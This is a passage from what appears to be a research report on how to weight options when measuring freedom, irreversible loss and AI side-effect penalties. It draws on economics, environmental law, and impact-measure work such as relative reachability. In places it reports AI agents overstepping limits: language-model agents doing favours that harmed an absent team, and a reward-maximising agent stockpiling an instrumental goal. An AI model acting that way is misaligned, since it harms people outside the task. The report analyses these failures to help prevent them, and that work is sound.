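1. By the first axiom, {tea} ~ {juice}. Adding coffee to both gives {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, coffee}, by independence.
2. By the first axiom again, {coffee} ~ {water}. Adding juice to both gives {juice, coffee} ~ {juice, water}.
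3. By transitivity, {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, water}.

Any two pairs therefore tie. Any two menus of three also tie, by the same reasoning. Adding milk to both pairs gives {tea, coffee, milk} ~ {juice, water, milk}, and replacing milk with cola in the second menu gives {juice, water, milk} ~ {juice, water, cola}. Monotonicity gives {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea}, and adding milk to both sides gives {tea, coffee, milk} ≻ {tea, milk}. Since all pairs tie and all triples tie, every triple ranks above every pair.

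The neutrality comes from the first axiom. Suppose each item has a positive weight and a menu's score is the sum of its weights. This ranking satisfies monotonicity, because a second item always adds something, and independence, because a new item adds the same amount to both scores. But it satisfies the first axiom only if all the weights are equal. Someone who accepted only the other two axioms could still give a heart operation a thousand times the weight of a cup of tea. Jones and Sugden had proposed the first axiom nearly a decade earlier, as the "principle of no choice".

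Other axioms lead to a weighted count. Barberà and colleagues describe a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, who assume that removing any option from a menu reduces freedom. They also assume that when people share a scarce stock of options, reallocating the options can't give everyone more freedom. It follows that each option can be assigned a numerical weight so that the menu with the larger total weight offers more freedom. The theorem doesn't determine how large each weight should be.

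Counting options also works only for finite menus, and a shopper can usually buy infinitely many combinations of goods. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed conditions for ranking infinite menus, and ranking them by volume is one way to meet those conditions. If a shopper has m pounds and two goods cost p and q pounds a kilogram, the affordable combinations form a triangle with an area of m²/(2pq). Halving the price of either good doubles the area, even if one is bread and the other is caviar.

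### Awful options and near-duplicates

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. Sen imagined two sets of rules for going home from the office, one permitting only hopping on one leg and the other only walking normally. Each offers only one option, so the axiom ranks them equal in freedom, which Sen thought absurd for someone who would much rather walk. The theorem extends the problem to larger menus, so that three awful meals offer as much freedom as three good ones. Sen also rejected monotonicity, because a person who may already walk gains nothing from permission to hop.

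Defenders of the axiom can reply by distinguishing, as the philosopher Martin van Hees does, between how much freedom a menu offers and how valuable that freedom is. On this view, the hopper and the walker have equally little choice, even if the walker's single option is worth more. This saves the axiom as a claim about quantity, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two options to protect, because that decision depends on what the options are worth.

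Even a little information about preferences conflicts with the first axiom. Jones and Sugden considered the preferences that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position. They called an option significant if at least one reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. But suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop:

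- {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant;
- {hop} ~ {walk}, by the first axiom;
- {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant.

Together these imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, so we have to reject at least one of the three principles. Sugden later argued against the principle about significant options. If a restaurant adds an obviously superior dish to three evenly matched ones, the diner no longer has to think about which to order, and the menu may offer less scope for meaningful choice.

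Pattanaik and Xu gave up the first axiom in one of their later rules. To compare two menus, they keep only the options that some reasonable person would rank best on the menu they come from. They then remove any option that every reasonable person would pass over for something on the other menu, and count what remains. If one menu offers only walking and the other only hopping, they remove hopping and keep walking, so the walker has more freedom, by one option to none. The rule doesn't need the walker's own preferences, but somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

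Near-duplicates are a problem for a different axiom, independence. Suppose one traveller can take a train or a red car, and another can take a blue car or a red car, where the cars differ only in colour. Both travellers have two options by count, although the first plainly has more choice. Independence fails here because a train and a blue car might offer equal freedom on their own, but adding a red car to the train increases freedom much more than adding it to the blue car.

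In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule for this case, which Nehring and Puppe discuss in *Diversity*. Someone marks each pair of options as similar or not, then sorts the menu into the fewest groups in which all the options are similar to each other. The number of groups is the score, so the two cars score 1, and a car with a train scores 2. Nehring and Puppe object that the rule doesn't account for degrees of similarity. It can also give odd results when similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a buyer finds red similar to orange, and orange similar to yellow, but not red to yellow. The three colours score 2. Losing red lowers the score to 1, but losing orange leaves it at 2.

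### Weights from future tastes and from attributes

People often keep options open because they don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modelled somebody who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. In the usual form of the model, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

where s runs over the tastes the person might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of each, and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with taste s. A menu is therefore worth the average value of its best item across the possible tastes.

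Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to read on the journey or to carry shopping. The train is worth 10 for reading and 4 for shopping, while a car is worth 4 for reading and 10 for shopping. Either one alone is worth 7 on average, and having both available is worth 10. Hopping is worth 0 in both cases, so it adds nothing. A second car also adds nothing, unless the traveller might come to care about its colour. The model can therefore handle both awful options and near-duplicates. It gives no option a fixed weight, because what an option adds depends on what else is on the menu.

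The model needs a list of possible tastes, with a probability for each and a value for every option under it. People's preferences between menus can't supply all of this. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. Tripling all the values under one taste and dividing its probability by three doesn't change how menus compare. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove that data on what people later pick from their menus can identify the probabilities, if people anticipate their own choices correctly. But people sometimes overlook a taste they will turn out to have, and then their choice of menu gives too little weight to the options that would satisfy it. If one of those options is permanently lost before they pick from the menu, their later choices can't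 reveal how often they would have picked it.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, put weights on attributes instead of options. The value of a set is

v(S) = Σ λ(f)

where the sum runs over every attribute f that at least one member of the set has, and λ(f) is its weight. Each attribute counts once, however many members share it. Their example has whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose being a mammal has a weight of 4, each mammal's own features have a weight of 2, and the shark's own features, including being a fish, have a weight of 6. The three species together are worth 14. If whales die out, the loss is only 2, because rhinoceroses are still mammals. If rhinoceroses die out afterwards, the loss is 6, because the last mammal has gone.

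This approach requires knowing which attributes matter to people and how much, which can be a lot of information. Any group of species might share an attribute that the others lack, so ten species have 1,023 possible attributes. Comparing species two at a time takes at most 90 judgements, but Nehring and Puppe prove that such comparisons are enough only under certain conditions. For example, the comparisons are enough for a strict family tree, in which two attributes overlap only when one includes the other, as "vertebrate" includes "mammal", but not when each pair among three species may share an attribute that the third lacks.

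The table applies each rule to the traveller's options. The attribute weights are 5 for being a car, 5 for being a train, 1 for hopping and 0.5 for each colour.

| Rule | Hop | Train | Blue car, red car | Blue car, train | What it needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Nothing about what they want |
| Number of groups of similar options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Which options they find alike |
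| Average value over future tastes | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | Their possible tastes, with probabilities and values |
| Total weight of attributes | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10.5 | Which attributes matter, and how much |

### Measuring freedom without ranking the options

The philosopher Ian Carter defends measures of freedom that ignore what options are worth. He separates the value of a specific freedom, such as the freedom to practise medicine, from the value of freedom as such. People have reason to want freedom in general, partly because they can't foresee which options will matter. Carter argues that if a measure weights each option by its worth, it measures the worth of the options, and nobody can then use it to ask whether having more freedom is valuable in itself. He would measure how much a person is able to do, including which actions the person can combine, regardless of the merits of those actions.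 This requires information about what prevents people from acting, but not about what they want.

Another philosopher, Hillel Steiner, proposes a simpler neutral measure. Given a list of actions, he divides the number a person is free to perform by the total.

Carter's argument is a good reason to keep the amount of freedom separate from its value, but the appeal to ignorance is weaker support for equal weights. Kreps also assumed that people are uncertain about what they will want, yet he arrived at unequal weights, because people can be confident that some options won't matter even if they can't say which ones will.

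The measures for machines have close counterparts here. Relative reachability tracks the fall in a ratio like Steiner's, with states in place of actions, and Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom plays the same role for attainable goals as the first axiom does for single options. Redescribing one state as several has the same effect on a count as adding a near-duplicate. Attribute weights could also counter the "what the hell effect", since losing the last vase in a row would eliminate the attribute the vases shared and so incur the largest penalty.

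### Irreversible damage in environmental law

Environmental rules often mention irreversibility, and they need some way to exclude trivial losses. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes nearly the same wording from the United Nations climate convention and from a San Francisco ordinance.

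Read literally, the word "or" means that permanent damage qualifies even when it is trivial. The other words exclude only some trivial losses. A permanent change that harms nothing is not "damage". The measures also have to be cost-effective, but the cheapest way of preventing a loss can meet that test even when the loss hardly matters. The declaration stays workable mainly because it only removes one excuse for delay and doesn't require any particular measure.

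The United States' National Environmental Policy Act has an even wider trigger. It requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, however small. An agency only has to discuss the commitment and may then go ahead, so a trivial one requires little more than a paragraph.

Judges consider the seriousness of a loss more closely when they can stop a project altogether. Some American courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and that an injunction should normally follow. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption in 1987 and told courts to weigh the harms on each side, although it agreed that environmental damage is often permanent. The lower courts had already made an exception for injunctions that would themselves do irreparable harm, such as by preventing the removal of diseased trees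 before an infection spread through a forest. In these American examples, a rule can cover every permanent loss if its consequences are mild, but somebody has to judge how serious the loss is if the rule stops people from acting.

Sunstein argues that irreversibility alone can't justify special precautions, since time runs only one way and every loss is permanent if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Sunstein also sees no need for special precautions against the permanent loss of a wisdom tooth or a very small forest with no wildlife, or against a minuscule permanent rise in global temperature that does little or no harm. At a minimum, the change must be for the worse and reach a certain size. On this reading, permanence only makes a serious harm more serious. Sunstein then considers two candidates for a more distinctive idea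 of irreversibility, option value and uniqueness.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic account of option value. Their example is a redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cutting. Suppose logging is worth 6 in each of two periods, and keeping the forest is worth 5 in the first. In the second period, keeping it will be worth 12 with probability 0.4 or 1 with probability 0.6, and the authorities will learn which before the period starts.

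| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Log now | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Keep the forest for both periods | 5 + (0.4 × 12) + (0.6 × 1) = 10.4 |
| Keep it now, log later whatever happens | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Keep it now, decide after learning its value | 5 + (0.4 × 12) + (0.6 × 6) = 13.4 |

Logging now looks best if the authorities ignore the chance to learn, but keeping the forest is better once they take it into account. The option value is 2.4, the difference between 13.4 and the 11 they could get from the best fixed plan that starts by keeping the forest.

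This calculation excludes trivial losses without a separate threshold. If the forest could never be worth more than 6 in the second period, the authorities would log it whatever they learned, and the option value would be 0. Sunstein's small forest is probably such a case, and so is the wisdom tooth. But to calculate the option value, the authorities need to estimate what people might come to want from the forest and how likely that is, which is much the same information that Kreps's model requires.

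Option value doesn't always favour caution, because precautions can be irreversible too. A government that spends money on cutting emissions can't get it back if climate change turns out to be mild. Fisher wrote in 2001 that, in the abstract, these conditions could justify either waiting or acting early. Sunstein thought the likely losses from climate change were large enough to justify the spending. He also points out that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, as when a country binds itself with a constitution. A rule that always favours more options would count that choice as a loss.

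Sunstein's other candidate, uniqueness, comes from environmental ethics. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that nothing else could take its place. They don't value tigers the way they value money, and an artificial watercourse is no substitute for a wild river. People still trade such things off against other goods, so their value isn't infinite. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough, which is also the difficulty with the widow's bucket of bath water.

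If uniqueness were the only test, trivial losses such as a wisdom tooth would count, because no two wisdom teeth are exactly alike. Sunstein's 2008 conclusion reserves particular attention for "cherished and qualitatively distinctive goods", and the word "cherished" excludes the tooth. Applying that criterion requires knowing what people cherish. Sunstein concedes that this conception is hard to put into practice and doesn't point to any particular version of a precautionary rule.

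## Where weights on options could come from

Sunstein's criterion requires knowing what people cherish, and so does any count that treats some losses as worse than others. In AI research, that knowledge takes the form of weights. Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both cases of one formula:

d = Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

The sum runs over the options x, which are states in relative reachability and auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation. V_x measures how well the agent can attain x from a given state, w_x is the weight on x, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Both measures are value-neutral because they give every option the same weight, 1 divided by the number of options.

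Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and suggested learning the weights from human feedback. Their experiments used equal weights, as does some later work. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent imagines several ways of valuing its surroundings, and its penalty is the unweighted average of the harm under all of them. Lindner and colleagues agree that the formula can include information about values, but they consider how to specify it an open problem, because a designer can misjudge weights just as easily as a reward function.

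### Weights as probabilities of later use

A weight can represent the probability that somebody will want the option later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020) rewarded an agent for remaining able to do an unknown later task drawn from a probability distribution F. They made every goal state equally likely, which in a deterministic world creates the same incentives as relative reachability, but suggested learning F from human feedback instead.

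On this reading, equal weights are a forecast of what people will want. In the 20-state hospital model, the egg is whole in 18 states and the record is stored in 10. Equal weights therefore imply a 90% chance that the next task needs a whole egg and only a 50% chance that it needs the record, which nobody who works on a ward would predict.

The 2020 method values every later task at 1, so probability alone leaves out how much each task matters. A doctor may have only a 1% chance of needing the note about a patient's allergy, but not having it could be disastrous. If that loss is 1,000 points, the expected loss from deleting the note is 10. If there is a 90% chance that somebody will want a coffee cup, and they would lose 1 point without it, the expected loss from destroying the cup is only 0.9. A weight should therefore combine how likely people are to want something with how much they would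 lose without it.

### The egg and the record with weights

Suppose the hospital puts a weight of 0.01 on the egg being intact and 0.99 on the record being stored. V is 1 for an option the robot can still bring about and 0 for one it can't. Breaking the egg then scores 0.01 × (1 − 0) + 0.99 × (1 − 1) = 0.01, and deleting the record scores 0.99.

| Action | Equal count over 20 states | Weighted count |
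|---|---|---|
| Move the egg | 0 | 0 |
| Break the egg | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Delete the record | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Do both | 0.95 | 1 |

The order of events no longer matters, because deleting the record counts as a loss of 0.99 whether or not the egg is whole. Splitting the egg's nine positions into 90 doesn't change anything either, because the weight belongs to "egg intact" and not to each position.

With the weights, any β between about 20.2 and 3,000 stops the robot from deleting the record for 20 points but still lets it cook a breakfast worth 30. No value of β could do both before.

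The weights don't have to be accurate for this to work. A suitable β exists whenever the egg's weight is less than 1.5 times the record's, so equal weights of 0.5 would work. The equal count failed because its ratio was 1.8, above that limit. Most of the benefit comes from choosing "egg intact" and "record stored" as the options to weigh, and from not getting their relative importance badly wrong.

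### Feedback on what the agent does

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested how well an agent can learn penalties from different kinds of feedback. In one simulation, the agent pushes a box across a room and may dirty a rug. In another, it drives through puddles. The penalty is 10 for splashing a pedestrian and 5 for speeding through any other puddle, but the agent doesn't know these penalties at the start.

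The agent collects feedback and fits a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the penalty in situations without feedback. It then makes a new plan. The task comes first, and the agent may give up only a limited amount of performance, called the slack, to avoid side effects. If the quickest route over the rug takes 20 steps and the quickest clean route takes 23, the agent needs a slack of 3 steps to keep the rug clean.

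| Feedback | What the agent concludes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A person gives the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | The action has that penalty | People find exact numbers hard to give |
| A person rejects every action with a side effect | All rejected actions are equally bad | The agent can't rank harms |
| A person rejects only actions with severe side effects | Everything else is fine | The agent never learns about mild harms |
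| A person stops the agent and names an acceptable action | Every other action in that state is bad | The agent avoids harmless alternatives |
| A person demonstrates the task | Wherever the agent would have acted differently, its own choice is bad | The agent avoids harmless alternatives and learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |

Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the harm considerably after 500 answers, and corrections also worked with little feedback. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more of them did not always help.

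Strict approval did worse when the agent couldn't avoid every side effect and had to choose the least bad one. In the earlier example of the egg and the record, a nurse who disapproves of both breakages gives them the same penalty, so the agent still has equal weights even though it learned from a person. It needs graded feedback to learn that one breakage is worse.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also adapted relative reachability to use penalties learned from random questions. This version performed poorly however many questions the agent asked, but did much better with the true penalties, sometimes matching an agent that knew everything about the side effects. The comparison is rough, because the original method rests on assumptions that don't hold in their setting, but it suggests that a reasonable formula can perform poorly if its weights are wrong.

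Feedback can't make up for features that the agent's model lacks. When the researchers removed floor type from the model, the feedback became contradictory, because pushing the box was harmful in some places and harmless in others that looked identical to the agent. A hospital robot whose model doesn't show whether a record has a backup would have the same problem.

People also won't answer thousands of questions. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets a robot choose which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The robot asks for detailed feedback in a few critical states, where it would learn the most about how severe side effects are, and for less demanding feedback elsewhere.

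Software can supply some feedback automatically. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, some of which can harm an absent team. Of the favours that the researchers set up as traps, 43.9% did harm. An explicit penalty for harming the absent team reduced this to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

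The researchers then tried an automatic check that reports downstream errors. Harm fell to 25.5% when the check listed the files that the agents had edited in the previous round, and to 20.7% when it identified the exact code responsible. The agents also granted more favours than before (82.5% and 87%, respectively), so they seem to have found safer ways of helping. The check works because somebody has already written tests for what the software must keep doing. But it reports an error only after something has broken, so it is better suited to code that a programmer can restore than to a record with no backup.

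Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent could learn to avoid side effects in general from human oversight alone, because that depends on how varied its training is. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable and suggested combining it with oversight. In the 2020 paper, they proposed using such a penalty as the starting point for a learned reward. An agent could then start with equal weights on all options and adjust them in response to human feedback.

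### What people have already arranged

A robot may be able to learn weights without human feedback. Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually lived in a place before a robot arrives and have arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in a room where it could easily have been broken, people have probably been walking around it.

Suppose staff clear out the ward's disk every month. If they don't care about a patient's record, there is a 10% chance that they delete it at each clear-out, so its chance of surviving 30 clear-outs is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%. If they do care, it certainly survives. A robot that starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and finds the record still there after 30 clear-outs, should be about 96% sure that staff care about it. By contrast, eggs disappear from the kitchen every morning, which suggests that nobody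 minds breaking them.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for many features at once. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for some time to get what she wants, with occasional mistakes. For any set of weights on the features, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the world as the robot finds it, adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there. It then adjusts the weights to make the observed state as likely as possible, and the robot adds the resulting reward to its task reward.

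The new algorithm passed the battery test that equal-weight relative reachability had failed, because one battery was already missing and the toy train was still running. It also inferred from a basket of apples that Alice wanted apples picked, even though the task reward was zero. But its inference about the battery was partly wrong: it inferred that Alice disliked having batteries, because disliking batteries and wanting a running train explain the scene almost equally well.

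The method fails when people have never had a chance to cause the damage. If nobody ever clears out the ward's disk, the record survives whether or not anyone cares about it, and the robot's estimate stays at 50%. In one test, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase's survival, and broke it. The robot did avoid the distant vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because she would have passed it from some of the possible starting points.

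Shah and colleagues add that their method would not show that people want oxygen in the air, even though they need it, because they did not put it there. Some of the most serious irreversible losses could also be of things people need but did not create.

The tests also relied on a complete model of how the world works, a hand-written list of features and an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. The robot learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long, it still learns what not to break but underestimates her positive wishes, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

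Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to make a robot interfere with ordinary change, because it treats the starting state as the standard. This didn't happen in the toy-train test. The algorithm put no weight on the train's position because it didn't help explain the scene.

### Asking before acting

When its surroundings offer no clues, a robot can ask a person which features of the world it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides these features into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until a person says otherwise. The division amounts to giving free features a weight of 0 and locked features weights so large that no reward can justify changing them.

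Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the person, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. In the researchers' example, it has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It might cross a carpet, move either of two boxes or open a door. A third box and a second door aren't on any route it would choose, so it doesn't ask about them.

If the robot can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a better question. Suppose its safe route takes 10 minutes, crossing the carpet would cut this to 2, and moving a box would cut it to 6. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free, and it loses 4 minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, and it loses 8. It should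 therefore ask about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets in random places. Their algorithm found the best question by this standard much faster than an exhaustive search. Its lead over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The robot had a complete model of the building, but it could not infer anything about the other carpets from permission to dirty one. In the worst case, each further relevant feature doubles the number of plans to compute.

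A 2020 follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot that stops work when it has no safe plan is no use where some harm is unavoidable and people want to minimize it. A yes or no answer is enough to separate the egg from the record, but it doesn't help the robot choose between two things it has been told never to touch.

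Language-model agents may also need training before they ask at all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* includes tasks where it is unclear which contact the user means. The researchers trained several versions of their agent on examples of what not to do, and none learned to ask.

A neutral count could help an AI decide when to ask for feedback. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact score as a cue to ask the designer for feedback, instead of simply penalizing the action. The hospital robot would then ask about both the egg and the record, and get its weights from the answers. It would ask many unnecessary questions about eggs, but a person could answer them all at once by saying that breaking eggs is fine.

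### Surveys of what people tolerate

Surveys can give a designer weights before a robot is deployed in a home or on a road. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports two surveys about side effects that were unpleasant but not dangerous, each with 180 valid responses from online workers over 30.

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| A car gives a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes | 87.77% |
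| A household robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 76.66% |
| A car brakes hard at a stop sign | 57.22% |

A designer could weight an effect by the share of people who would not tolerate it. The weights would be about 0.12 for the bumpy ride, 0.23 for the wet wall and 0.43 for the hard braking, which is a plausible order. But the share measures how many people object, not how strongly. Something that mildly annoys 43% of people would outweigh something that devastates 5%, and the widow's bucket of bath water would receive almost no weight.

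The respondents also scored their tolerance from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.06 for the household robot and 3.17 for the car, but respondents disagreed a good deal. About a third of those in the household survey said that their trust might suffer if the side effects continued. A single tolerance score can therefore understate how much people mind side effects that continue.

Asking people what they would pay gives more information about how strongly they feel. In the household survey, 74.45% were willing to lay down a protective sheet to limit the damage, and 64.39% of those would pay $10 for it, so about 48% of all respondents would pay at least $10 to avoid the damage. This measure is imperfect because the answers were hypothetical and $10 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. The sheet is also another way to deal with a missing weight, because it protects the surface even if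 the robot has no information that anyone cares about the surface.

A more recent user study, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), looked at control instead of damage. Participants rated how in control they felt with household robots at four levels of autonomy, and ranked the robots for tasks that carried different risks. Answers like these don't measure how much a broken plate matters, but they could help a designer decide which tasks a robot should leave to a person or ask about first.

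### Experts and language models

The simplest source of weights is an expert who writes them down. Researchers set the simulated penalties this way, deciding that splashing a pedestrian was twice as bad as speeding through any other puddle. Experts can only weigh losses that somebody has thought to list, but they can account for things that habits and surveys tend to miss. For example, a hospital records manager knows that doctors seldom read an allergy note and that it may save a life when they do.

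A language model can give an estimate for anything a designer can describe in words, including options that come up only after the robot has started work. Heitzig and Potham proposed using one to list typical human goals. A designer could also ask the model how likely people are to want each option and how much they would lose without it, then multiply the two answers to get a weight. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, researchers have mostly studied unwanted effects in language-model agents during testing, for example by having another model imitate the agent's tools.

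Such estimates could depend on how the designer phrases the question. Suppose a model gives a patient's whole record a weight of 0.9, but gives each of its ten sections 0.4 when asked about them separately. Deleting the record would score 0.9 by the first weight, or 4 by the sum of the section weights. A designer can check for this inconsistency by asking about the same loss at several levels of detail. Agreement between raters is another useful test, as it was for Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility ratings.

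A language model's estimates would probably be good enough for the egg and the record, since the robot would go wrong only if the model rated the egg at least 1.5 times as important as the record. The bucket of bath water is harder, because a model relying on what it has learned about people in general would probably judge the water easy to replace. The robot would then kick it over unless somebody had mentioned the husband.

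## Whether weighting brings back the problem of specifying values

An expert, a survey or a language model can probably supply good enough weights for the egg and the record. But such weights are open to Turner's two objections to measures that depend on values: an imperfect measure could fail just when it is needed, and a perfect one would make the safeguard redundant.

An imperfect measure gives less protection when its errors have the same source as the errors in the task reward. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital robot's task reward leaves out patients' records, and a 10% chance that the measure gives them a weight of 0. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If both come from the same faulty training data, the chance of both is 10%, and the penalty adds no protection. Raising β doesn't help, because it multiplies a weight of 0.

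Lindner and colleagues explain why the weights may be especially hard to get right. They split an ideal reward function into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Designers can anticipate most of what matters to the task because they have thought about it, but the second part has to cover anything that could go wrong along the way. Weights are an attempt to specify that second part for every state the system might reach.

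### Why a loss penalty is less than a full objective

Whether a good weighted measure would be redundant depends on how it treats gains. If the function f in the general formula lets gains offset losses, an agent that minimises the measure maximises a weighted total of everything on the list. With the right list and weights, that total could replace the task reward, as Turner said.

If f ignores gains, as in relative reachability, the measure can't fall below 0, and doing nothing already scores 0. An agent told only to minimise it would never act, so even a designer with excellent weights for losses still needs a task reward. The designer has to weight losing a patient's record more heavily than losing an egg, but doesn't have to encode in the weights whether the patient should have an operation. Turner's redundancy argument doesn't apply to this kind of measure, but the argument about shared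 errors does.

Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no downsides ought to use it, but a penalty that counts only losses gives it no reason to. A designer who wants to reward such discoveries has to solve more of the original problem of specifying values.

Rewarding gains also makes it more dangerous to put weight on something that people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example in which even a small reward for an instrumental goal leads an agent that maximises average reward to stay at that goal instead of moving on to what people actually want. A hospital robot rewarded for having medicine in stock might keep the medicine and treat nobody. A loss-only measure would not reward the robot for stockpiling, but it would still penalise it for each dose used.

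### How much of human values the weights need

Armstrong replies that a measure needs only the values people share, such as that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly but needn't worry about convection currents. Defining what people agree on is strictly easier than defining everything they value. Armstrong still expected defining these shared values to be much harder than the rest of the work on impact measures, but this was an intuition based mainly on failed attempts.

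The reply works well for ordinary losses, but agreement about familiar cases doesn't settle unfamiliar ones. Arbital gives the example of programmers who train an AI on the category "person" and never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which is frozen in the hope of later revival. By most simple physical measures, the brain resembles a rock more than a living person, so the AI will probably classify it as an object. The programmers would want the AI to be careful with the brain, but for reasons that didn't come up in any of the training cases. So even if everyone supported a weight on "people unharmed", that weight might not protect the brain.

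Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much information an objective needs. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective, judged only by outcomes, and ask how many bits that objective must contain about the designer's true preferences to avoid catastrophe. Their lower limit is

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(a‖b)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The safety threshold is a, and b is slightly above the score the agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

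D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If a is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. The bound includes the factor 1/p because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to list many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

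The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes of equal value and expect the number to stay very large, but they leave fuller analysis to later work. The assumption matters a lot because human preferences have many regularities. For example, someone who knows that patients need their records can compare millions of outcomes at once.

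Weights on a short list of options need far less information. In the hospital example, the designer only needs to know that the record matters more than the egg, which is one bit. Ranking ten options takes about 22 bits. These figures leave out what the designer had to know to choose the options, which is probably most of the information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a little information can be enough if the agent's capabilities are limited. Their agent maximises the objective it was given, minus a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour. Under a mild condition, any number of bits of information above zero is enough for some objective and penalty strength to do better than the default. An impact penalty has much the same structure, so the result supports Krakovna's view that weights may need less input than learning human values in general. It doesn't show how to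 find the right strength, and designers have the same difficulty with β.

Krakovna tentatively suggested on the AXRP podcast that a separate impact term would be easier to interpret. This is plausible when the weights belong to named options. A records manager who reads "patient record: 0" in a list of weights will notice the mistake at once, but would have trouble finding it inside a neural network that outputs a single reward. Inspection works less well for things that nobody put on the list, because the manager has no entry to check.

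### How much harm wrong weights can do

Wrong weights can change a loss score by only a limited amount. The following derivation is original to this report. Let w be the learned weights and v the correct ones, where each set is nonnegative and sums to 1. For a given action, let L give the share of each option that is lost, from 0 to 1.

1. The two scores are Σ wL and Σ vL, so they differ by Σ (w − v)L.
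2. Both sets sum to 1, so the total by which w is too high on some options equals the total by which it is too low on others. Each total is half of Σ |w − v|.
3. The gap between the scores is largest when the action destroys every option that w overrates and nothing else, or every option that it underrates and nothing else.

The error in any score is therefore at most

½ Σ |w − v|

If the correct weights are 0.01 for the egg and 0.99 for the record, and the robot has learned 0.05 and 0.95, no score is wrong by more than 0.04. With β at 100, no penalty is wrong by more than 4 points. The robot may overrate the loss from one plan and underrate the loss from another, so it may choose a plan that is worse by up to 8 points under the correct weights. "Less information" can also be measured in bits. If the record's weight is rounded to the nearest hundredth and the egg gets the rest, the weights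 can be specified in less than 7 bits, and no score changes by more than 0.005.

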